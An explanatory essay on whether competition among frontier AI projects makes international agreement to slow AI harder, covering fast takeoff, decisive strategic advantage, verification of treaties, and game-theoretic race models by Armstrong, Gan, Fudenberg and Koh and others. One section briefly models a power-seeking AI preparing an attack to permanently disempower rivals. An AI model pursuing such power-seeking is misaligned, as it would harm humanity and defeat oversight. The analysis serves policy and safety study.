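# How competing AI projects affect the prospects for international agreement on AI development

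## The claim and the background it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. As of October 2026, about a dozen organisations build systems at or near that level, nearly all of them companies in the United States or China. An AI project is any organisation, private or state-run, that develops frontier AI under its own control. Many writers on AI policy think that the more AI projects compete with one another, the harder governments will find it to agree on slowing or controlling AI, especially if AI could soon improve very fast.

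The claim combines several factors that can vary independently: the number of developers, the rivalry between them, whether they are companies or arms of a government, and how fast the technology is moving. Two hostile states with a secret laboratory each would be much stronger rivals than five laboratories in one country that are on good terms and under one regulator. Evidence that rivalry is harmful therefore doesn't by itself show that having more developers is harmful.

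### Fast takeoff and the time it leaves

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years, usually because AI does the AI research. The best-known argument for expecting one is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, lays out the argument. Human-level AI attracts money and people, and a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware. Eventually the AI does much of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. A smarter system is a better researcher, so each round of improvement speeds up the next. Bostrom also expects improvements to become easier to find.

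The concern for governments is that a takeoff could greatly widen the gap between the leading AI project and the next. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. In *Superintelligence 7*, her summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) notes that leading technology projects of the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead normally matters little, but during a takeoff it could be enormous. A project that starts its own takeoff just after the leader may still be far less capable when the leader completes its takeoff.

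*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. At that pace, a rival six months behind would be missing as much progress as five years brings at the ordinary rate.

In a draft on whether one superintelligent AI or several would shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a simple test for whether a lead is decisive. The first power-seeking AI prevails if A < L + D, where A is the time it needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower a rival, D is the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and L is the lag between them. If, for example, the lag averages 60 days, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, with a modest spread around each, a single winner is close to certain. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time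 of 30, the probability of a single winner drops to about 0.3 per cent.

The length of the takeoff does not appear in that inequality because the model assumes that both sides go through it at the same speed. This result, which appears to contradict Bostrom, holds only if attack and defence times stay fixed. When capabilities rise steeply, a more advanced AI should need less time to prepare an attack, and the same lag in months then matters more.

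Diplomats, meanwhile, would still work at their usual speed. They would have to notice what is happening, agree on what it means, draft terms and set up verification (checking that the parties keep to the terms). If the takeoff lasts a year, they have a year to do all of this, and the balance between the parties shifts as they negotiate. A government that expects to be far ahead within months has little reason to sign an agreement before then.

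A signed agreement would also be vulnerable to breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. A faster takeoff shortens the response window, the time a party has to act on a rival's breakout before it becomes decisive. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) compare this with nuclear treaties, where other states can punish a violator after the fact. A covert takeoff could leave the violator strong enough to ignore the punishment.

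### Where the claim comes from

Carl Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, attributes the claim to others. Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down so that developers had time to make it safe. Others, who expected an "intelligence explosion" (roughly, a fast takeoff), replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some of them cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman himself asked how far the nuclear comparison holds.

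His answer two years later, written with Stuart Armstrong, is that AI gives states more reason to agree but also makes agreement harder. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and a state that lagged by a few years could still deter an attack. Shulman and Armstrong doubt that this would hold in an intelligence explosion, when a few months could bring many generations of technology. At the tenfold pace above, the four years between the American and Soviet tests would be equivalent to forty. Every state therefore has cause to fear a rival's success.

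Every state also has reason to fear a rival's mistake, because an accident with advanced AI could threaten all of humanity, while the gains would go to whoever developed it first. When one developer moves faster, it can increase the risk of catastrophe for everyone else. That added risk is a hazard externality, and a developer that considers only its own interest will ignore it. Shulman and Armstrong add that the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risk are the most likely to take the lead. Ordinary advances in AI also bring large economic gains, so a government that wants to restrict them has to give up some of those gains now to guard against a danger it cannot yet demonstrate.

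Bostrom discussed the same dynamic in 2014. *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the reading group, summarises his pages on collaboration. If several projects are close to success and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would make progress safer and slower, reduce conflict, and divide the benefits more fairly. Bostrom thought it best to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, though few people see a reason to do so at that stage. On this account, rivalry is chiefly a danger that collaboration would remedy. The claim concerns a separate question, which is whether rivals can bring themselves to collaborate.

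The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in a comment in the same instalment, doubted that this simple picture fits the AI industry. He pointed out that companies that sell to customers may profit from safety, and that AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful at all. A highly secretive international project also makes less sense if progress turns out to be slow and difficult.

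By 2024 the argument had moved into American politics, where people used it mostly to call for faster development. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. The same year, as Rendall and colleagues recount, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI first. Rendall and colleagues think this is a mistake, because China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and an American sprint could provoke it to do so.

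### Two games

Developers are in a race when each gains by arriving before the others and so has a reason to be less cautious. The alternative is pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than one could, and includes pausing. Whether two rivals can agree to pace depends on how each ranks the four possible outcomes. In the tables below, 4 is a side's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and side A's number comes first.

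In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paced. Promises do not help, because the payoffs themselves have to change, for example through a penalty larger than the gain from racing.

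In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to pace if B paces and to race if B races. If p is A's estimate of the chance that B will pace, and the numbers measure value, then pacing is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Pacing is worth more when p is above one half. Penalties are unnecessary in this game if each side can see well enough what the other is doing.

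The two tables differ only in how A and B rank pacing together against racing alone. Suppose a side that races while the other paces gains an advantage worth g but also faces an extra risk of catastrophe, which makes it worse off by h. If g is larger than h, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if h is larger, it is a trust dilemma. In Aschenbrenner's picture, g is very large. The same is presumably true for Donald Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, denies that going fast is clearly good even from a selfish point of view, which means that h may well be larger than g.

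Nobody has measured either quantity, so governments act on their beliefs about both. Two governments can therefore face the same facts but be in different strategic situations. This is a serious obstacle to agreement, and it would exist even if the world had only two AI projects.

### Four ways more projects could hinder agreement

The effect of competition that writers discuss most is the pressure to hurry. A leader with more rivals close behind has less time for caution, and in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, whose abstract MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) reproduces, more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger. *AI risk model*, a blog post on single and multiple AIs, describes how projects that take longer over safety may never get to deploy if whoever deploys first can dominate the rest. The pressure to hurry could both hinder and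 help diplomacy, because each project would lose more by pausing alone but all of them would gain more from a joint pause.

The number of parties that have to consent also matters. In the trust dilemma, suppose that pacing pays only if everyone else paces too. If A thinks each of n other parties has an independent probability q of keeping its word, then A needs qⁿ to exceed one half before pacing is worthwhile. With one partner, q has to be above 50 per cent. With two it has to be above 71 per cent, with five above 87, and with ten above 93. In practice parties watch each other and tend to keep or break their word together, so assuming independence understates both the chance that all of them comply and the chance that none do. Even so, the confidence A needs in each party tends to rise with the number of parties.

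This route, though, depends on the number of negotiating parties, which need not match the number of companies. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 has two parties, however many laboratories each country has. A merger between two American companies would leave one fewer company racing to develop AI but would not change the number of governments.

That holds only if a government can bind its companies, since a state's promise to slow AI development is worth nothing unless private firms have to comply. International law does little to help. *The Role and Regulation of Corporations* (2009), an article on companies whose products could contribute to nuclear weapons, finds that the obligations in treaties and UN resolutions fall only on states, and that the system fails where states are unwilling or unable to meet them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence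 and Global Security*, sees two AI races at once, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with no meaningful regulation of either. He notes that the federal government has resisted attempts by individual US states to regulate and has left the matter to Congress. Having more companies makes the problem worse, because it means more lobbying and more licences to enforce, but a single private company would pose the same problem if it were powerful enough.

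Extra projects most obviously harm an agreement by making compliance harder to inspect. Shulman and Armstrong thought that verifying an AI treaty would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout each country, because AI research, unlike a bomb programme, needs no rare materials. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expects governments to find large projects easy to watch, but small projects hard to trace if they were secret from the start. One participant in the reading group inferred from this that governments would be inclined towards racing, because they can take over the most successful projects more easily than they can ban every project.

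*AI risk model* observes that the chance of at least one containment failure also grows with the number of projects, and the same calculation applies to cheating on an agreement. If each project has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the terms, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with two projects and 40 per cent with ten. An agreement might survive one or two cheats in a slow takeoff, but a single cheat could end it in a fast one. This is therefore the way in which a faster takeoff and a larger number of projects each make the other more damaging to an agreement.

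### The case that several projects help

There is also a reasonable argument that competition between AI projects improves the prospects for agreement. States have usually limited arms when neither side expected to win outright. According to an article in War on the Rocks on verifying AI agreements, some arms-control treaties rest partly on an acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and an AI race that could end in a durable monopoly may offer no such basis. By the same reasoning, if several projects are roughly level, none can count on a monopoly, so each has more reason to negotiate.

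Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that as more projects compete, the lag between the first success and the second will shrink, and in their inequality a shorter lag (L) makes a lone winner less likely. They also prefer a world with several superintelligent AIs. If each AI had a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, they argue, humanity would do better with many AIs, a tenth of them allies, than with a single AI that would probably not be one. *AI risk model* doubts this, arguing that people could easily be harmed in conflicts between the AIs. That dispute is about what AIs would do after a takeoff, so it has little bearing on whether governments can agree before one.

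The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, unintentionally gives another reason to think that parity helps. It distrusts any deal with China because, it argues, China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, and so gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. This objection would not apply if China were level with the United States.

But more projects do not necessarily mean more balance, since two evenly matched projects are more balanced than ten with one far ahead. Even parity has a drawback, because either of two evenly matched projects can win by cutting corners. The counter-claim is strongest when there are a few evenly matched projects and takeoff is slow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that slow takeoffs are likely to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power, at least in the short term, and so to give more time for safety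 work.

### The projects in October 2026

The table lists the main projects by country, with the owner where it is a different company. None is a government laboratory. The table omits Alibaba and ByteDance, which also build large models in China.

| Country | Project and owner | Latest leading model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| United States | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
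| United States | Google (Alphabet) | Gemini 4 Argon |
| United States | Meta | Muse Spark; Muse Glimmer (open weights) |
| United States | xAI (SpaceX) | Grok 4.6 |
| China | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open weights) |
| China | Zhipu | GLM-5.3 (open weights) |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (open weights) |
| China | DeepSeek (High-Flyer) | V4.1 Flash (open weights) |
| France | Mistral | Mistral Large family |

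The top of the field is crowded, with three leading companies releasing or announcing new models within four weeks. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic unveiled Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026), and Google announced Argon, with restricted access, on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026).

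The four Chinese projects in the table are behind the best American one, and all four release open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the model's parameters. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of general capability (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, September 2026). Xiaomi puts its own model at 46.3 on the same index, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, September 2026). The best Chinese model, which is also the best open-weight model, is therefore about 12 points behind the best American one.

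The argument about decisive advantage depends on the size of a lead in months, and points on an index do not convert neatly into months. The gap does show that the closest competition is among American companies, which one government could in principle regulate. Open weights complicate this, because anyone who downloads a model gets much of the developer's progress without repeating the work.

### How near a fast takeoff is

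The argument about response windows is much weaker if takeoff is decades away, or slow when it comes. Expert forecasts have been moving earlier. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which estimated a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Many experts now expect human-level AI within a decade.

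A September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion by 22 researchers gives tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028, according to Exame (September 2026) in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. Automated research would drive a fast takeoff, but how much it would speed up AI progress is a separate question, so the extrapolations don't predict a takeoff in 2028. But Anthropic says its Claude models already "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, as Reuters (September 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure deserves some caution.

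Independent tests have produced less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the agents' research judgement lags behind their coding, and a self-sustaining takeoff would need both.

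Forecasters also remain far apart. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century. The institute has also said that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Some doubts about the mechanism itself are older. Grace's 2014 post quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher and never saw one choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with getting lots of detail right. If progress depends mostly on such detail, a small group is unlikely to leap ahead of everyone else. In a guest note to the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold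 jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This objection has weakened as budgets have grown, since by the same estimate a team with 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump. Rendall and colleagues report a further objection from sceptics, that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change the balance of power. That objection applies whatever the budget.

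Doubts about a sudden AI takeoff weaken the case for racing as much as they weaken the fear of a race. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the *Astral Codex Ten* blog, makes this point to people who dismiss such a takeoff as science fiction but still insist that their country has to win. It argues that without a sudden takeoff, AI is more like electricity or the stealth bomber, and a country that comes second can steal the technology and catch up.

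## Mathematical models of a race between several developers

Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models of an AI race to study the effect of adding a developer. In each model, every developer pursues its own interest, taking into account what the others are doing. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice. The models' results sometimes differ, mostly because the modelers made different assumptions about what a new developer brings to the race.

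### Skill, safety and enmity

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

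The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 6, skill can be worth up to six points, while abandoning every precaution gains a team only one. If μ is close to zero, the most reckless team wins.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

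Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

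s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

The number of teams and their enmity appear in this formula only as a product. Doubling the number of teams therefore does as much harm as doubling the enmity between them. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 take the same precautions as two teams with an enmity of 1.

The paper also covers the case where each team knows only its own skill and the case where all teams know each other's skill. The table below uses the paper's formulas to give the probability of disaster in two races, one between bitter rivals where skill matters little and one between milder rivals where skill matters a lot.

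| What teams know | Two teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | Five teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | Two teams (μ = 6, e = 0.5) | Five teams (μ = 6, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

When every team's skill is public, the danger depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader can therefore set its safety at Δ/e, the highest level at which overtaking is not worth the risk to the second team. Extra teams make a close runner-up more likely, so they always increase the danger.

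Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams gamble, so a disaster requires a weak winner, which means that every team must be weak. Adding teams makes that less likely. If skill matters enough, this effect outweighs the extra pressure to cut corners, as in the last two columns of the table. But the exception is narrow. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is only about 5 per cent in both cases. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it usually helps to encourage teams to merge.

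The model has no timeline. Each team decides once how careful to be, and no team can react to what another does. The model therefore cannot show how long a takeoff would last or whether rivals could agree to slow down.

### How fast labs choose to go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a race in which developers choose their speed. The model covers a takeoff from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs has its own compute and decides what share to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

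The risk of catastrophe grows as AI becomes more capable and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

Slower development gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. Gan measures the net benefit by the value of a month, V, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the takeoff). If V is 1 per cent a month, another month of delay lowers that total by 0.01. A lab accepts the delay only if V exceeds a threshold.

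The hurdle comes from comparing what one lab gains and loses by arriving a month later. Its own AI accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the total falls by V/N. Against this, the lab receives all its income a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate r. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. With N equal labs, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), where κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. As a fraction of everything the lab expects to earn, the loss is κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab is indifferent when the benefit equals the two costs:

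V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, they all slow down together. The hazard falls by the full V and no lab falls behind the others, so the hurdle is just r.

The racing hurdle is higher for two reasons. Each lab ignores the harm to the other N−1 labs, and this hazard externality adds (N−1)r. Each lab also hurries to take the prize from the others, which adds κ(N−1)π, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from this.

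Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month and κ at 7.5 per cent. The prize is worth three times the business that each lab keeps whether or not it wins, so π is 3/(3+N). The hurdles, in per cent a month, are then:

- Two labs: 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.60 = 5.0
- Three labs: 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.50 = 8.3
- Four labs: 4 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 3 × 0.43 = 10.6

For five labs the same formula gives 12.5. A higher hurdle means that labs go faster:

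| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five racing labs | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a second lab increases the risk most, raising the probability of catastrophe from 6 to 53 per cent. The probability is low with one lab because the formula then gives a hurdle of r, the same as under a common rule. Adding a fifth lab does not change the probability, because four labs already spend everything on research except the 5 per cent reserved for safety. On these numbers, a merger that reduced the number of labs from four to three would lower the risk only slightly.

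The intensity of the rivalry matters about as much as the number of labs. If the prize depended half as strongly on arriving early, three labs would take 29.4 months and face a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, a slightly better result than two labs would get in the original contest.

### How far to trust the numbers

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent risk at full speed and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also used that example's 40 per cent risk under strict regulation to set how quickly safety research reduces the danger. The size of the prize, the discount rate, the 50 per cent research share and a doubling of compute every six months are also assumptions.

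Gan then chose the value of κ at which three labs would spend half their compute on research, so the row for three labs is an input and only the other rows are results. At that κ, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which seems a fairly moderate advantage.

The gap between the hurdle under racing and the hurdle under a common rule depends heavily on the level of danger. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent, but the hurdle under racing is about 7 times as high as under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the main case.

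The level of danger also affects how much of the risk comes from the contest and how much from the externality. In the main case, removing only the contest lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, while removing only the externality lowers it to 33 per cent. These reductions add up to more than the whole gap in risk between racing and a common rule because the contest and the externality make each other worse. The contest's share of the gap therefore depends on which of them Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, that share is 65 per cent in the main case and 44 per cent at the lower level of danger.

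The effect of the number of labs depends most on how much danger a new lab is assumed to add. In the main case, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. Adding a fourth lab therefore makes each of the other three less dangerous, which is hard to believe if the new lab has its own data centres and models.

Gan also tries a version in which the hazard per lab is fixed at a third of the original three-lab total. The hurdle then becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π. The first term no longer grows with the number of labs, N. In the second term, 1 − 1/N rises because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from, but π falls because the prize is a smaller part of a larger industry. The hurdle is 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five.

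In this version, each lab moves at the same speed whether there are two labs or five. Five labs therefore create two and a half times as much hazard as two, which raises the total risk. Gan finds that total risk increases with every lab added, up to the five tested.

### Faster takeoffs

Gan's model also gives some support to the idea that a faster takeoff makes the race worse. With κ held fixed, three labs spend 33 per cent of their compute on research if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, 50 per cent if it lasts 18 months, and 95 per cent if it lasts 12 months or less.

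This happens because Gan assumes the same total danger at full speed however long the takeoff lasts. A short takeoff concentrates that danger in fewer months, so spending an extra month at a given stage is riskier and a month of delay does less good on balance. The risk rises from 66 per cent for a 36-month takeoff to 77 per cent for a nine-month one, a smaller change than the one in the labs' behaviour.

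### What could slow the labs down

In Gan's model, competing labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule if every lab immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead, which would remove the contest. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's AI, so each would take the whole hazard into account, which would remove the externality.

In practice, labs keep some research private and publish the rest late. The mathematical model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published research too. The open weights that Chinese companies release fall well short of full and immediate sharing, since a company can use an AI system internally before releasing its weights and need not reveal how it built the system.

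Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of three labs slows to the rule's pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring. If the lab cuts its research share only to 10 per cent, its rivals reduce theirs only to 46 per cent.

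The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, does not limit speed, so in the model labs race as fast as before. Audits could still lead labs to do more safety work. But if every lab used 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5, each would also race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule, the risk would be 4 per cent.

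### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A new AI project may compete for the same chips and researchers as existing projects rather than bring new resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model this case with a fixed pool of resources that firms divide between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) When more firms share the pool, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

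They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026; two of the three researchers work at this public policy school). Firms in this position should welcome a rule that stops everyone, and the researchers suggest that this could explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the race.

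Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then put resources into both speed and precautions. A limit on compute could therefore increase the risk in a small market.

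Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by one firm. They argue that if a company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with the business a lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is small. Gan's main case falls exactly on the boundary between the two, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. These models do not establish whether companies would follow a cautious leader.

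Competition can delay AI releases as well as hasten them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI that may be unsafe. An advantage to moving first can cause premature releases, especially when the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself. Waiting for this reason makes most sense when the firm could survive and study a rival's failure, which it could not do if the failure were a global catastrophe.

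### When two firms can pace each other

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout the takeoff, so no lab can punish another for speeding up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each of two firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. Safety measures improve at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm's AI is more advanced than safety measures can handle. Pacing means advancing at speed g, in step with safety.

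In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and fall at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves. Whether the firms race or pace depends on how the effective hazard (roughly the average danger of racing, with more weight on the near future) compares with two thresholds.

The lower threshold is (1 − g)(α − β), where 1 − g is the extra speed that racing allows and α − β is what each firm gains when both advance together. If the hazard is below this threshold, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, and two firms that start level cannot sustain pacing. Because both prefer the race, they have no reason to agree to pace, so this is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma.

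If the hazard is above the upper threshold, (1 − g)α, a firm does better to slow down for a while even when its rival never does. It is then an equilibrium for both firms to pace, but no longer for both to race.

Between the thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the firms face a trust dilemma. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. Relative to its initial profit, a firm that starts level with its rival gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it prefers to race as well.

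Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, progress on safety is faster, or firms are more patient. Two firms that think the risk is small will race, and in this model racing is in their self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to pace.

### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay, L, to their model. A firm that secretly starts racing while its rival paces has built up a lead of L(1 − g) by the time the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up.

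In the same example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety, a firm whose rival notices cheating at once gets 0.345 from cheating and 0.400 from pacing, so it has no reason to cheat. If the rival never notices, the firm gets 0.417 from cheating, which is more than it gets from pacing. A long enough lag in detection therefore turns the trust dilemma into something close to a prisoner's dilemma.

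Transparency makes a difference only in the middle range of danger. Below the lower threshold, firms would race even if they could see everything. Above the upper threshold, they can sustain pacing however long the lag in observing one another. For the range in between, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

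*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the two economists, has a similar result for firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals do. If the firms cannot observe one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out, hoping another will stop first.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two firms, so it does not directly show how a third would change the outcome. A third firm would at least give each of the others another rival to watch.

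### Does it help to know more about rivals?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes a race more dangerous, and that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's skill. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Their conclusions seem to support opposite advice on whether AI projects should open themselves to inspection.

Part of the explanation is how much a small lead matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, so two teams that discover they are almost level have a strong reason to take fewer safety precautions. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so a small lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing that it wins.

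States compete harder when they learn they are close, and less when they learn they are far apart, because the laggard then has little chance of overtaking the leader. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners. States that know they are far apart respond by taking more care, but states that do not know where they stand are slower to do so, because they might be in a close race. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In less decisive races, it can be safer.

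If takeoff gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage, the race would be highly decisive, so the warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies most strongly to fast takeoffs.

The two papers also deal with different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when teams learn one another's skill and then choose a level of safety once, with no chance to react, so knowing how close a rival is can encourage a sprint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns whether its rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can respond if it is not, so knowing that the rival has not sped up can make a sprint unnecessary.

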